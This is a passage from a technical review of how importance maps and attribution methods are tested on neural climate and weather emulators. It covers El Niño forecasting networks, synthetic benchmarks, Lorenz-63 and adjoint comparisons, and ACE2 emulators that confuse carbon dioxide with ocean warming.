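Local maps make physical sense for the Alpine emulator, which predicts temperature on the same day as its inputs. El Niño develops over many months, so regions much further away can help forecast it.

Chen, Cui and colleagues trained CTEFNet on simulations of 2015–2100 from 18 climate models and tested it on data for 1980–2021. Its convolutional layers condense each month's maps, and a transformer, which can relate any month to any other, combines the results. The predicted El Niño index had a correlation above 0.5 with the observed index for forecasts up to 20 months ahead.

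Their composite maps explain predictions for November, when El Niño usually peaks, and for the following months until the event ended. The table lists the main sensitivities in four of the input months. Heat content is the heat stored in the upper ocean, and the mixed layer is the surface water that wind and waves keep stirred.

| Input month | An increase here raises the predicted index | An increase here lowers it |
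|---|---|---|
| Previous November | Heat content in the western Pacific | Mixed-layer depth across the tropical Pacific |
| April | Heat content across the Pacific, surface temperature in the east, westerly wind | Surface temperature and heat content in the tropical North Atlantic |
| August | Surface temperature further west in the Pacific, westerly wind | Surface temperature in the tropical Atlantic and eastern Indian Ocean |
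| October | Surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, heat content in the east | Heat content in the western Pacific, surface temperature in the tropical Atlantic and much of the Indian Ocean |

The Pacific results fit an established theory in which warm water builds up in the west and later spreads east. More heat in the western Pacific raises the predicted index a year ahead but lowers it one month ahead, because by then the heat should have moved. Maps of absolute values would hide this change of sign and highlight the western Pacific in both months.

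The Atlantic scores differ sharply from the purely local pattern in the Alpine and North Atlantic studies. But they are sensitivities, so they do not show that the Atlantic was unusually cool before these 11 events or how much it contributed to the forecasts.

*Deep learning-based ENSO modeling and its prediction and predictability study* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes the 3D-Geoformer, a transformer that uses upper-ocean temperatures at several depths and surface wind stress to predict El Niño up to a year and a half ahead. By changing the inputs and recording the effect on the predictions, Zhou and Zhang traced temperature anomalies along connected paths around the tropical Pacific. Several months of input history improved the long-range forecasts. *The 3D-Geoformer for ENSO studies* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies integrated gradients to the same model. The model focuses on the tropical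 Pacific, so it is less suited than CTEFNet to finding influences from other oceans.

Nearby data may be enough to forecast ENSO at short lead times. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) examines an earlier convolutional network whose gradients at first shrank almost to zero, which left no meaningful map. Fixing the gradients also improved the forecasts. The study then averaged maps over all 12 target months and gave the network only the data from areas with importance scores above 0.5. For forecasts one month ahead, these areas were in the tropical Pacific, and their data were sufficient.

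### Similar forecasts from different networks

Two networks that forecast equally well can produce very different importance maps. Chen, Cui and colleagues also tested a Swin Transformer, which processes its input in small windows. It predicted the El Niño index about as well as CTEFNet, but its gradients showed no physically meaningful pattern. The researchers suggest that convolutions help a network learn stable regional patterns from limited data.

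Preferring the map that matches existing theory risks dismissing something new that a network has found. But the Swin Transformer also did badly when compared with a physical model. Chen, Zhan and colleagues trained four networks to emulate simulated convection and compared their sensitivities with those of the physical model. The Swin Transformer had the second-lowest forecast error, but its sensitivities matched the physical model's no better than those of the least accurate network.

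Hui and colleagues compared three networks trained on output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific. For a ten-month-ahead prediction of one extreme El Niño, the convolutional network gave the smoothest map. The fully connected network's map had small-scale irregularities. The vision transformer divides its input into patches, and its map had visible patch-shaped artefacts.

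They also score maps for smoothness, because they expect physical processes in the ocean to usually produce smooth patterns. That is reasonable for the ocean, but a trained network may depend on a speckled pattern, in which case an accurate map would be speckled too.

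## Testing whether an importance map is right

Since neither smoothness nor agreement with theory shows that a map describes its network correctly, researchers need other tests.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Researchers can check a temperature forecast against the temperature that followed, but they rarely have correct scores to check an importance map against. They cannot read these scores directly from the network's weights, even though all the weights are available. The correct scores also depend on whether the question is about sensitivity or attribution, and on the baseline.

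Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding the right XAI method* that researchers dispute whether a correct explanation exists. Each method has its own mathematical definition, so each would have its own correct answer. Bommer and colleagues used two methods to explain one network's prediction for a simulated temperature map of the year 2068. In parts of the North Atlantic, the two methods' scores had opposite signs, and the maps give no way to tell which scores to believe.

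Removing the highest-scoring inputs and rerunning the network only partly tests whether an importance map is right. If removing one method's top inputs changes the prediction more than removing another's, the first method has found more influential inputs. But Mamalakis and colleagues note that removing a different set of inputs may change the prediction even more, so the better of the two maps could still be far from correct.

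Researchers have tested importance maps by creating artificial problems with known answers, scoring maps for properties a good map should have, and comparing maps with the equations of physical systems.

### Artificial data with known attributions

Mamalakis and colleagues built a problem with a known answer in much the same way as Krell and colleagues did to study correlated inputs. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, with 458 ocean cells and realistic correlations between them. A formula then turns each map into one number, which stands for the climate of some region:

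F(x) = C₁(x₁) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each local function Cᵢ is piecewise linear, with five bends, and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. Its slopes are random but similar to those of neighbouring cells. With a zero baseline, the cell's correct attribution is Cᵢ(xᵢ). For example, if the slope is 1 up to an anomaly of 1 °C and 3 above that, an anomaly of 2 °C contributes 1 + 3 = 4.

They trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained 99% of the variance in F, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then correlated the importance map for each of these test samples with the correct attributions.

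| Method | Average correlation with the correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion of single cells | About 0.8 |
| Input times gradient, and the equivalent LRP rule | About 0.8 |
| Input times gradient, applied to the linear regression | About 0.55 |
| Saliency and SmoothGrad | About 0 |

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule did worse than the other LRP rule. In one sample, its correlation with the correct map was only 0.58, even after the researchers removed the signs from the correct map to make the comparison easier.

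The gradient measures sensitivity, but the benchmark compared it with attributions, so the result for saliency does not mean that the gradient is wrong. In the example above, the correct sensitivity at 2 °C is 3 and the correct attribution is 4. A fair test would compare the gradient with the slopes of the local functions, which are also known.

The benchmark also cannot show which attribution method is best when inputs interact, because F is a sum of separate effects. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the same scores for such a function.

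### When the network is at fault

Occlusion should have matched the correct attributions perfectly. If a researcher applied it directly to F, setting cell i to zero would lower the output by Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0), which is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). Integrated gradients would also be correct, given enough steps. The gap between 0.8 and 1 for these two methods must therefore come from the network, which learned something slightly different from F. (Input times gradient is partly to blame for its own gap, since it would give 2 × 3 = 6 in the example instead of 4.)

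A network can explain 99% of the variance and still divide the credit wrongly between neighbouring cells, because their temperatures are so similar.

The mismatch can be much larger. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects near the edge. An accurate importance map of this network would leave the centre blank, so a benchmark that counts the central objects as important would mark the map as wrong.

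They solved this by setting the network's weights by hand, so that they knew what it computed. The network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. Its early layers detect the colours and its later layers count the pixels, so every pixel in a coloured patch has equal relevance. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable to a small trained network.

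On this network, Deep SHAP highlighted the correct pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour. The network cannot be the cause. Such a failure shows that a method is unreliable for some networks, but a success would be weaker evidence that it is reliable, because a trained network may work quite differently from a hand-designed one.

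### Circles, squares and convolutions

Mamalakis and colleagues built another benchmark for convolutional networks. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circular and square frames, and the network decides which shape covers more area. Relative to a blank image, each pixel in a circle should raise the score for "circles", and each pixel in a square should lower it. The table shows how closely the maps for their example images matched this pattern.

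| Method | Correlation with the correct attributions |
|---|---|
| LRP with alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers and an ordinary rule in the dense layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 0.1–0.2 |

The combined rule also had the highest correlations across many images, and alpha-1-beta-0 had the lowest. Alpha-1-beta-0 failed because it gave both shapes the same sign.

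The combined rule's success is harder to interpret. Every pixel counts equally towards a shape's area, so the correct map is flat within each shape, which favours methods that produce smooth maps. But a trained network might recognise a square by its corners or straight edges, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise about benchmarks of this type, and an accurate map would then be uneven. The network's high accuracy does not rule this out, because it does not show which pixels the network used.

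Mamalakis and colleagues also tested whether importance maps change when the numbers that represent an image change but the predictions don't. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes became 0 and the background became −1, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to keep the predictions the same. Saliency and Deep SHAP gave similar maps before and after the change. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and most LRP rules now highlighted only the outlines of the shapes and gave their interiors a score of zero.

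The integrated gradients map changed because the zero baseline, which had represented a blank image, now represented an image completely filled by a shape. Moving the baseline to −1 would have restored the original map. A researcher can apply the same test to an emulator by changing the units or reference level of one input variable and adjusting the first layer to compensate. If the map changes, the researcher needs to justify the zero baseline.

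### Scoring maps for general properties

Many networks have no artificial test case for which the correct importance map is known. Bommer and colleagues instead scored maps on five properties, using a fully connected network and a convolutional network that predict the decade from one year's global temperature map. The data came from 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080 by one climate model.

They put the results on a common scale by comparing each method with a random map:

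skill = (score − random map's score) / (perfect score − random map's score).

A skill of 0 means the method did no better than the random map, and a skill of 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the fully connected network.

| Property | Test | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input and measure how much the map changes | 0.85–0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Replace high-scoring cells and see how the prediction changes | Up to 0.6, highest for attribution methods |
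| Randomisation | Disturb the network's weights and measure how much the map changes | 0.58–0.99, highest for sensitivity methods |
| Complexity | Measure how strongly the scores concentrate in a few cells | Up to 0.47 |
| Localisation | Count how many of the highest-scoring cells lie in an expected region | Up to 0.33 |

These scores help only if the property is desirable for the network in question, and each of the five has exceptions.

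All the methods scored about the same on robustness, so the test did not help to choose between them. A useless method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score.

Higgs and colleagues object more fundamentally that a correct explanation should sometimes change abruptly, for example near a threshold or in a chaotic system. In the function max(0, a − 1), the correct sensitivity jumps from 0 to 1 as a passes 1 °C, so a method that gave similar scores on both sides would be robust but wrong. Low robustness is therefore a warning sign only where the physical response should be smooth.

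The faithfulness test favours attributions by design. In a linear model, replacing some inputs with their baseline values changes the prediction by exactly the sum of those inputs' attributions. Sensitivities do not measure this change. Bommer and colleagues computed two faithfulness scores, and one was negative for every sensitivity method, but that does not show that the gradients were inaccurate.

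The test also relies on replacing inputs, which can create states unlike any in the training data. To examine this problem, Zhang and colleagues gave their hand-built network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They found that tests based on replacing inputs became unreliable, even though the researchers knew exactly which pixels mattered.

Faithfulness scores can also rank methods differently from a benchmark. The combined LRP rule performed best on the circles-and-squares benchmark, but it was less faithful than input times gradient and integrated gradients on the convolutional network that predicted decades.

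**Randomisation.** Bommer and colleagues took their main randomisation test from work by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. It checks whether a map depends on what the network learned:

1. Compute the importance map for the trained network.
2. Disturb the weights in one layer with random noise.
3. Compute the map again for the same input and correlate it with the original.
4. Repeat for the other layers and average the correlations.

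A high correlation between the maps is a bad sign, because the map should change when the network does. The test can expose methods whose maps mostly reproduce patterns in the input. Attribution methods are at some risk of this because they multiply by the input.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two linear models have unrelated random weights and receive the same random anomalies, with all the numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The absolute values of their sensitivities are uncorrelated, but the absolute values of their attributions have a correlation of about 0.39 because both maps have large scores where the anomalies are large. The signed attributions are uncorrelated, which is another reason to keep the signs.

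The alpha-1-beta-0 rule had the lowest randomisation skill. It gives all scores the same sign, so its maps already resemble maps of absolute values. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a method that returned new random numbers every time would also pass.

**Complexity and localisation.** A map with a few strong patches is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. If a network recognises warming from small changes over most of the globe, the correct map is spread out.

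The localisation test needs a region where the importance scores should be high. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic because an earlier study had linked its patch of cooling to the network's predictions. All the methods scored poorly, and the team suggested that the region might have the wrong size or position. The test cannot show whether a poor result comes from a wrong map or a badly chosen region, so it works best when researchers have independent evidence of which region the network uses.

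Bommer and colleagues recommend deciding which properties matter for a task before comparing methods. The comparison also has to be repeated for each type of network, because the results for robustness, complexity and localisation differed between the two types they tested. The results for faithfulness and randomisation were similar.

### A system with known equations

Physics can provide a more direct check when the equations are known exactly. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, a drastic simplification of convection in a fluid:

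dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Their emulator takes the three variables and predicts their values 0.25 time units later, an interval that an ordinary numerical solver covers in 25 steps. It has three hidden layers with 128, 64 and 64 units. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data (R² = 0.9999).

To find the correct sensitivities, they differentiated the equations. If δx, δy and δz are small changes to the state, they evolve as

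dδx/dt = 10(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (28 − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz.

This is the system's tangent linear model. Running it for the 25 steps with a small initial change in one variable at a time gives the nine correct sensitivities for a state. The adjoint is the backward version of this calculation. The correct sensitivities vary from state to state because raising x pushes y up when z is below 28 and down when z is above 28.

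Higgs and colleagues combined these derivatives in three ways, to match the definitions of different methods.

| Reference | How they calculated it | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The derivatives themselves | Saliency |
| State-weighted attribution | Each derivative times the input's value | Input times gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated attribution | The average derivative between the baseline and the input, times the change in the input | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

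None of the references uses the network, so its errors cannot affect them. Higgs and colleagues tested seven methods on 500 states. When the method and the reference matched, the sizes of their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, except for alpha-1-beta-0. When they did not match, the correlations were 0.19 to 0.33. The signs agreed in 90–100% of cases for matching pairs and 65–76% for mismatched pairs. This gap is smaller because all three references contain the same derivatives.

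The mismatched results explain much of the disagreement between methods. When a study scores every method against a single reference, the scores mainly show which methods measure the same quantity as that reference. This happened with saliency in the benchmark that used artificial sea temperatures.

### Why good forecasts can come with bad explanations

The emulator's explanations matched the physical references least well in the states where its forecasts tended to be best. These states lie on the system's two lobes, where small changes grow slowly. The explanations matched better in the unstable corridor between the lobes, where forecasting is harder.

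To measure how unevenly small changes grow from each state, Higgs and colleagues divided the fastest growth in any direction by the slowest. As this ratio increased, the explanation error tended to fall for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error tended to rise, but the correlation was only 0.23, so the contrast between the two errors is a general tendency with many exceptions.

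It arises because training reduces forecast errors and never checks the sensitivities directly. The table shows the effect in a simplified example with two inputs. The forecast error is for inputs that differ by 0.1 and −0.1 from a state the network predicts perfectly. The explanation error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the correct and learned sensitivities, so it is zero if they have the same pattern.

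| | Stable state | Unstable state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sensitivities | (0.2, 0.1) | (5, 1) |
| Learned sensitivities | (0.1, 0.2) | (4.8, 1.2) |
| Forecast error | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Explanation error | 0.20 | 0.001 |

In the stable state, the network reverses the relative importance of the two inputs, but both effects are so weak that this adds little forecast error. In the unstable state, a mistake of the same relative size would cause large forecast errors, so training corrects it. Low forecast error in stable conditions is therefore weak evidence that an emulator has learned the right dependencies.

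The Lorenz-63 system is an unusually favourable test case because it has only three variables and researchers know its equations exactly. For the real atmosphere or ocean, the best available reference is a physical model, which has its own errors.

### Four networks and the adjoint of their own training model

Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of their four convection networks with the adjoint of the simulation that produced the training data, so differences between the two could not come from different physics.

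They explained the average temperature in a small target region after 20 steps. The table ranks the networks by the error of their complete forecasts, which stayed below about 12% for all four over 100 steps.

| Network | Forecast rank | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | About 0.3 |
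| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | About 0.3 |

A map of zeros would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks gave sensitivities further from the adjoint than that. Their cosine similarities were still positive, so they captured part of the pattern. The adjoint showed a continuous band of mostly one sign, following a rising or sinking current towards the target. In the Swin Transformer's map, this band broke up into patches of both signs. The networks separated in the same way for other target regions and longer lead times.

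The bad maps could have come from a fault in the gradients or from the networks. To find out which, Chen and colleagues changed the starting state by various amounts and reran both the simulation and the networks. Each network's response closely matched what its gradient predicted, but the responses of the less faithful networks differed from the simulation's. The maps of these networks correctly described their unphysical responses to changes in the starting state.

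A researcher can check a gradient against the network's own response for any emulator, because the check does not require an adjoint. Chen and colleagues did this for CTEFNet, the El Niño network, for which no trusted adjoint was available. If the gradient fails to predict the response to a small change, either the map was calculated incorrectly or the change was the wrong size. Any physically strange pattern in a map that passes the check comes from the network.

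### Adjoints of full weather models

Some weather centres and research groups maintain adjoints of full atmospheric models, mainly to correct a forecast's starting state with observations. These adjoints can also serve as references for neural weather models.

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) calculated how sensitive the storm Xynthia was to the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier, once with a neural network and once with the adjoint of a physical model. The two sets of sensitivities had very similar structures. When they let perturbations based on each set evolve, the effects on the storm were also similar.

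In the maps that Higgs and colleagues describe, the output was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. Both maps highlighted the same narrow filament of moist air as the main influence on the storm's growth, though the network's map was smoother. Their agreement is encouraging because the network had no adjoint to learn from, but it comes from one storm and one network.

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) reports a less favourable result for two other models, GraphCast and Google's NeuralGCM. GraphCast is entirely a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines conventional equations for large-scale air flow with neural networks for processes such as clouds and radiation. The paper used MPAS-A, a physical weather model with an adjoint, as the reference.

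They first checked that they had calculated GraphCast's derivatives correctly. For any small change δ to the input and any vector λ with one number per output, the derivative matrix J must satisfy

(Jδ) · λ = δ · (Jᵀλ).

The left side carries the change forwards through the network, and the right side carries λ backwards. The two results agreed to 15 digits, close to the limit of the computer's precision. The derivatives also predicted GraphCast's response to small changes.

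They then explained the temperature at one point in the jet stream, about 10 kilometres above the ground, using the state of the atmosphere six hours earlier.

| Input | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Wave-like pattern upstream | No sensitivity except at the target point itself |
| West–east wind | Smooth pattern upstream | Similar pattern, but noisier and with a strong spot at the target point |
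| Humidity | Weak pattern upstream | Pattern upstream about ten times as strong, with a strong spot at the target point |

The spot at the target point is physically implausible because a jet stream of 60 metres per second carries air about 1,300 kilometres in six hours, so the conditions that matter should mostly lie upstream. Changing the wind at the same point and following the effect forwards gave a matching result, with a strong disturbance remaining where it had started in GraphCast but not in MPAS-A.

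One possible cause is that GraphCast predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current state. This addition alone makes every output depend on the earlier value at the same point. The predicted change would have to cancel that dependence wherever the wind has carried the air away, and it may not do so fully.

NeuralGCM's sensitivities had a more realistic pattern upstream, as expected given its conventional equations for air flow. They also contained noise at several heights, especially for temperature. Tian and colleagues think the noise probably comes from the model's neural networks.

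The check to 15 digits shows that the map described GraphCast exactly, so the implausible spot comes from the network rather than from an error in the map. Smoothing the map or switching to a method with cleaner results would only hide the spot.

An exact gradient can still be useful for controlling the network. Higgs and colleagues cite a study that used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting states and reduced its ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The adjustments worked because the gradients correctly predicted how GraphCast would respond. The adjusted states were not necessarily closer to the real atmosphere, since some adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

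A speaker at a workshop hosted by ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, argued that training on average error generally produces unrealistic gradients. When the future is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the possible outcomes, so training favours networks that damp the small disturbances from which different outcomes grow. The argument is plausible, but the slides give no measurement to support it, and the Xynthia result suggests that networks trained this way can still have useful sensitivities for forecasts at least 36 hours ahead.

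MPAS-A is also an imperfect reference, because its adjoint covers the flow of air but leaves out convection, radiation and other processes smaller than the grid. Humidity affects the atmosphere largely through those processes, so some of GraphCast's much stronger sensitivity to humidity could be real. The omission is less likely to explain the spot at the target point, because Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit the influence of these processes.

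## Testing whether the dependence holds in the climate

A barometer usually falls before rain. Suppose a network forecasts rain from barometer readings, and its importance map gives the latest reading a high score. The map is right about the network if lowering that reading in the input raises the predicted chance of rain. But moving the needle of a real barometer does not cause rain, because the low reading and the rain both come from the weather system overhead.

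The network has learned how likely rain is when the barometer shows a certain value, P(rain | reading). The probability of rain after someone moves the needle is a different quantity, P(rain | do(reading)), where "do" means that the value is set from outside. Saliency and occlusion set a network's inputs from outside, so they can establish what changes its output. They describe causes in the climate only if the climate would respond to the same change in the same way.

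To test whether the climate depends on an input as the emulator does, researchers need an intervention with a known result. They can't rerun the past century with less carbon dioxide, so they use a physical model in place of the climate. They train an emulator on the model's output, make the same change in both and compare the results. Agreement shows that the emulator has learned the physical model's causal relationships, which may still differ from the Earth's. Accuracy on the historical record is a weaker test, which *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls necessary but insufficient.

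### Carbon dioxide as a clock

Carbon dioxide rises so steadily through the historical record that an emulator can use it "as a clock rather than as a forcing", as Yermakov and colleagues put it. Sea surface temperature tracks time less closely because its trend is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year swings.

Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature also rise together, so the record does not settle how much of the warming over land to credit to each. Suppose the ocean warms by 0.6 °C over the record while carbon dioxide, on a convenient scale, goes from 0 to 1. With S for the ocean's warming and C for carbon dioxide, three formulas give the same warming over land:

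| Formula for land warming | Over the record | Over the record, C held at 0 | Ocean 4 °C warmer, C unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1.5S + 0.1C | 1.0 °C | 0.9 °C | +6.0 °C |
| Network A: 0.5S + 0.7C | 1.0 °C | 0.3 °C | +2.0 °C |
| Network B: −0.2S + 1.12C | 1.0 °C | −0.12 °C | −0.8 °C |

No test on the historical record could distinguish the formulas, because their inputs carry the same information there. Network B predicts that the land cools when the ocean warms, because its negative ocean coefficient offsets a carbon dioxide coefficient that is too large. The numbers are invented, but the ACE2 emulators failed in much the same ways.

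### Changing one input without the other

In a physical model, a warmer ocean warms the land even if carbon dioxide stays constant. Winds carry warmer and moister air inland, and the atmosphere emits more infrared radiation toward the surface. Physical models given observed ocean temperatures reproduce historical global warming even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues tested a version of the emulator ACE2 trained on SHiELD, a physical model of the atmosphere from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and let the ocean warm as observed, the emulator lost much of its near-surface warming, mainly over land at high latitudes. Its stratosphere stopped cooling, which is correct because carbon dioxide causes the cooling there. The emulator had therefore learned a sound dependence on carbon dioxide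 for stratospheric temperature but not for near-surface temperature.

The earlier study had no SHiELD run with fixed carbon dioxide for comparison. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) made one in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, holding the concentration at its 1979 level. Under the same conditions, the earlier emulator warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, clearly less than SHiELD did.

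The fault was clearer under a larger change, with the whole ocean 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide at historical levels. The emulator predicted that the air would warm only slightly over the ocean and would cool over land. Its rainfall response was still surprisingly realistic, so a researcher who checked only rainfall would have missed the problem.

The opposite test raises carbon dioxide before the ocean has had time to warm. The emulator in *ACE2-SOM* (2024) works with a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. Its training data came from SHiELD simulations that had settled at one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration. When the researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the ocean warmed at a reasonable rate, but the lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days and the stratosphere in less than 15. In SHiELD, the stratosphere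 took about 60 days to cool, and the lower atmosphere warmed slowly with the ocean.

The jump violated conservation of energy, since the air gained far more heat and moisture than the incoming energy could supply. The ocean warmed at a realistic rate partly because the emulator sent too much infrared radiation down to the water and too much back up, and these errors largely cancelled. The excess upward radiation, 5 to 10 watts per square metre, would have required water 0.9 to 1.7 °C warmer than in SHiELD, but the water was never that much warmer.

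In this emulator, carbon dioxide seems to have served more as a label for one of three climates than as an indicator of time. The emulator's response to a gradual increase in carbon dioxide is further evidence for this. In the training data, stratospheric moisture happened to be higher at twice the recent concentration than at one or four times. As carbon dioxide rose from one to four times the recent level, the emulator's stratosphere became moister and then drier again, in sudden shifts that SHiELD did not show.

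Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs removes the shortcut, but the ocean's effect is still hard to learn. Henn and colleagues tested a version of ACE2 with no carbon dioxide input, and it still underestimated recent warming. Training with masked variables reduced this error but did not remove it.

### What an importance map could have revealed

One experiment in *ACE2-SOM* is close to an importance calculation. The researchers kept the atmospheric state fixed, changed only the carbon dioxide input, and recorded the radiation the emulator predicted. This is occlusion of a single variable, with several replacement values.

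For some outputs, the correct response is known from physics. More carbon dioxide should reduce the infrared radiation escaping to space and increase the infrared radiation reaching the ground, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the concentration. ACE2-SOM got both directions right but missed the logarithmic shape. It predicted a change in the infrared radiation leaving the ground, which should stay the same because it depends on the surface temperature. It also predicted changes in sunlight at the surface, on which carbon dioxide has very little direct effect.

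An importance map for the upward infrared radiation could therefore have exposed a fault before anyone ran a long simulation, but it would have needed careful interpretation. ACE2 receives carbon dioxide as a uniform field on a grid of 180 by 360 cells, so a saliency map divides the gas's influence among 64,800 scores. Each score may be tiny, so carbon dioxide could look irrelevant when plotted on the same colour scale as ocean temperature. The effect of changing the concentration everywhere is the sum of all the scores.

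Testing only one trained copy of ACE2-SOM could also have missed a false dependence on carbon dioxide. The chosen copy correctly showed almost no effect of carbon dioxide on the sunlight reflected to space, but copies with other random starting weights showed an effect.

For near-surface temperature, a map would have been much less useful. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, so a high score for it looks physically plausible. The score was too high compared with the ocean's, but no simple rule gives the correct ratio. A researcher looking for plausible patterns might well have taken the map as a sign that the emulator represented global warming correctly. Only the SHiELD run with fixed carbon dioxide showed how large the error was.

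### Random carbon dioxide

Clark and colleagues dealt with the correlation by creating data without it. They ran nine SHiELD simulations of five years each, all with the same ocean temperatures: a repeating average year plus a uniform warming that grew by 1 °C per year. Every 30 days, they drew a new carbon dioxide concentration at random,

X = 2ⁿ X₀,

where n is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. The central concentration X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level of 363 parts per million, with three simulations for each. Concentrations could therefore range from about 90 to 5,800 parts per million. The draws are uniform in the exponent because each doubling has roughly the same effect on radiation, and 30 days gives the stratosphere time to adjust to each new value.

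Randomising carbon dioxide in the training data works for the same reason as randomising treatment in a medical trial. The random values do not depend on the ocean's temperature, so an emulator that attributes the ocean's effect to carbon dioxide will make large errors during training.

The new emulator trained on 90 simulated years: 30 of historical climate, 30 of settled climates and 30 from the random simulations. That is a quarter less than ACE2-SOM had. For comparison, Clark and colleagues trained the same network on 90 years without any random data. (They also tried a constraint that conserves global energy. It slowed the jump after quadrupling in the networks without random data, but made little difference once those data were included.)

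| Experiment | Earlier emulator | New network without random data | New network with random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level | Too little surface warming | Surface reasonable, stratosphere too cold | Both accurate |
| Ocean 4 °C warmer | Land cools | Better, but not accurate | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
| New random concentrations | Surface temperature follows carbon dioxide | Smaller errors, but stratosphere adjusts in steps | Accurate |
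| Carbon dioxide quadrupled | Atmosphere jumps to its final state | Slower, but still too fast | Accurate timing |

The earlier emulator is the ACE2 version trained on historical SHiELD data in the first two rows and ACE2-SOM in the last two. The middle column matters because the new network differs from both in design and training method. Those changes helped, but the random data were decisive. Ten years after the quadrupling, the network trained without the random data had still not settled into the correct climate.

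Adding random data also improved the maps of individual processes. In SHiELD, evaporation over the ocean decreases in the first week after a quadrupling. The network with random data reproduced this decrease, while ACE2-SOM and the network without random data showed an increase over most of the ocean. The network with random data also reproduced the drop in reflected sunlight that results from fewer low clouds, although clouds are not among its variables.

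The new emulator was stable in only three of four 1,000-year simulations. In year 506 of the other, its stratosphere shifted abruptly and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Sea ice follows a fixed yearly cycle when the emulator runs with the slab ocean, and methane and aerosols are not inputs. The larger limitation is that only a physical model can produce data from a randomised atmosphere. Observations cannot provide them, so separating the two causes means accepting SHiELD's own errors.

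### Is a uniformly warmer ocean a fair test?

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, object that uniform ocean warming is physically unrealistic, since actual warming varies from place to place. They also doubt that success in one scenario shows general robustness. They propose using existing data instead, by training an emulator on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one.

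To see whether this predicts performance in a changing climate, they trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that did better across seasons also tended to do better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025.

The seasonal test takes little compute and is realistic, but it would not have found the carbon dioxide fault, because a network could handle summer well and still attribute the wrong shares of long-term warming to the ocean and carbon dioxide. The uniform-warming experiment is informative here because its unrealistic setup separates causes that change together in every realistic case.

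Past climates offer a test between these extremes. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator on conditions from 6,000 years ago, using a physical simulation as the reference. Those conditions differ from today's mainly in the patterns of heating and wind, so the emulator did not have to handle extreme input values. It captured large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but reproduced interactions deep in the ocean poorly. Versions from later in training had lower average errors on standard tests but were not always better on this one.

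### Warming the ocean one patch at a time

Green's function experiments extend the idea from one variable to a whole map. The researcher warms one patch of ocean, simulates the atmosphere for years and records the average response, then repeats this for the next patch. The method resembles occlusion on a larger scale, except that the patch stays warm throughout a long rollout, whereas occlusion usually changes the input to one prediction. It also adds a known amount of heat instead of replacing the patch with a neutral value.

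The usual output is the planet's net radiation, N, the energy arriving from the sun minus the energy going back to space. N depends on where the surface warms, which affects how much the planet eventually warms. Warm water in the western tropical Pacific heats the upper air over a wide area. This makes the air over the cooler eastern Pacific more stable, which favours low clouds, so the planet reflects more sunlight. Warming in the eastern Pacific breaks up those clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight.

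Each patch gets a warm run and a cool run, with a peak change of 2 °C that fades towards the edges. The sensitivity to patch p is

Sₚ = (N_warm − N_cool) / (2⟨ΔTₚ⟩),

where ⟨ΔTₚ⟩ is the patch's warming averaged over the whole ice-free ocean. For a typical tropical patch this is only about 0.016 °C, so the global effect is small and chance variations matter.

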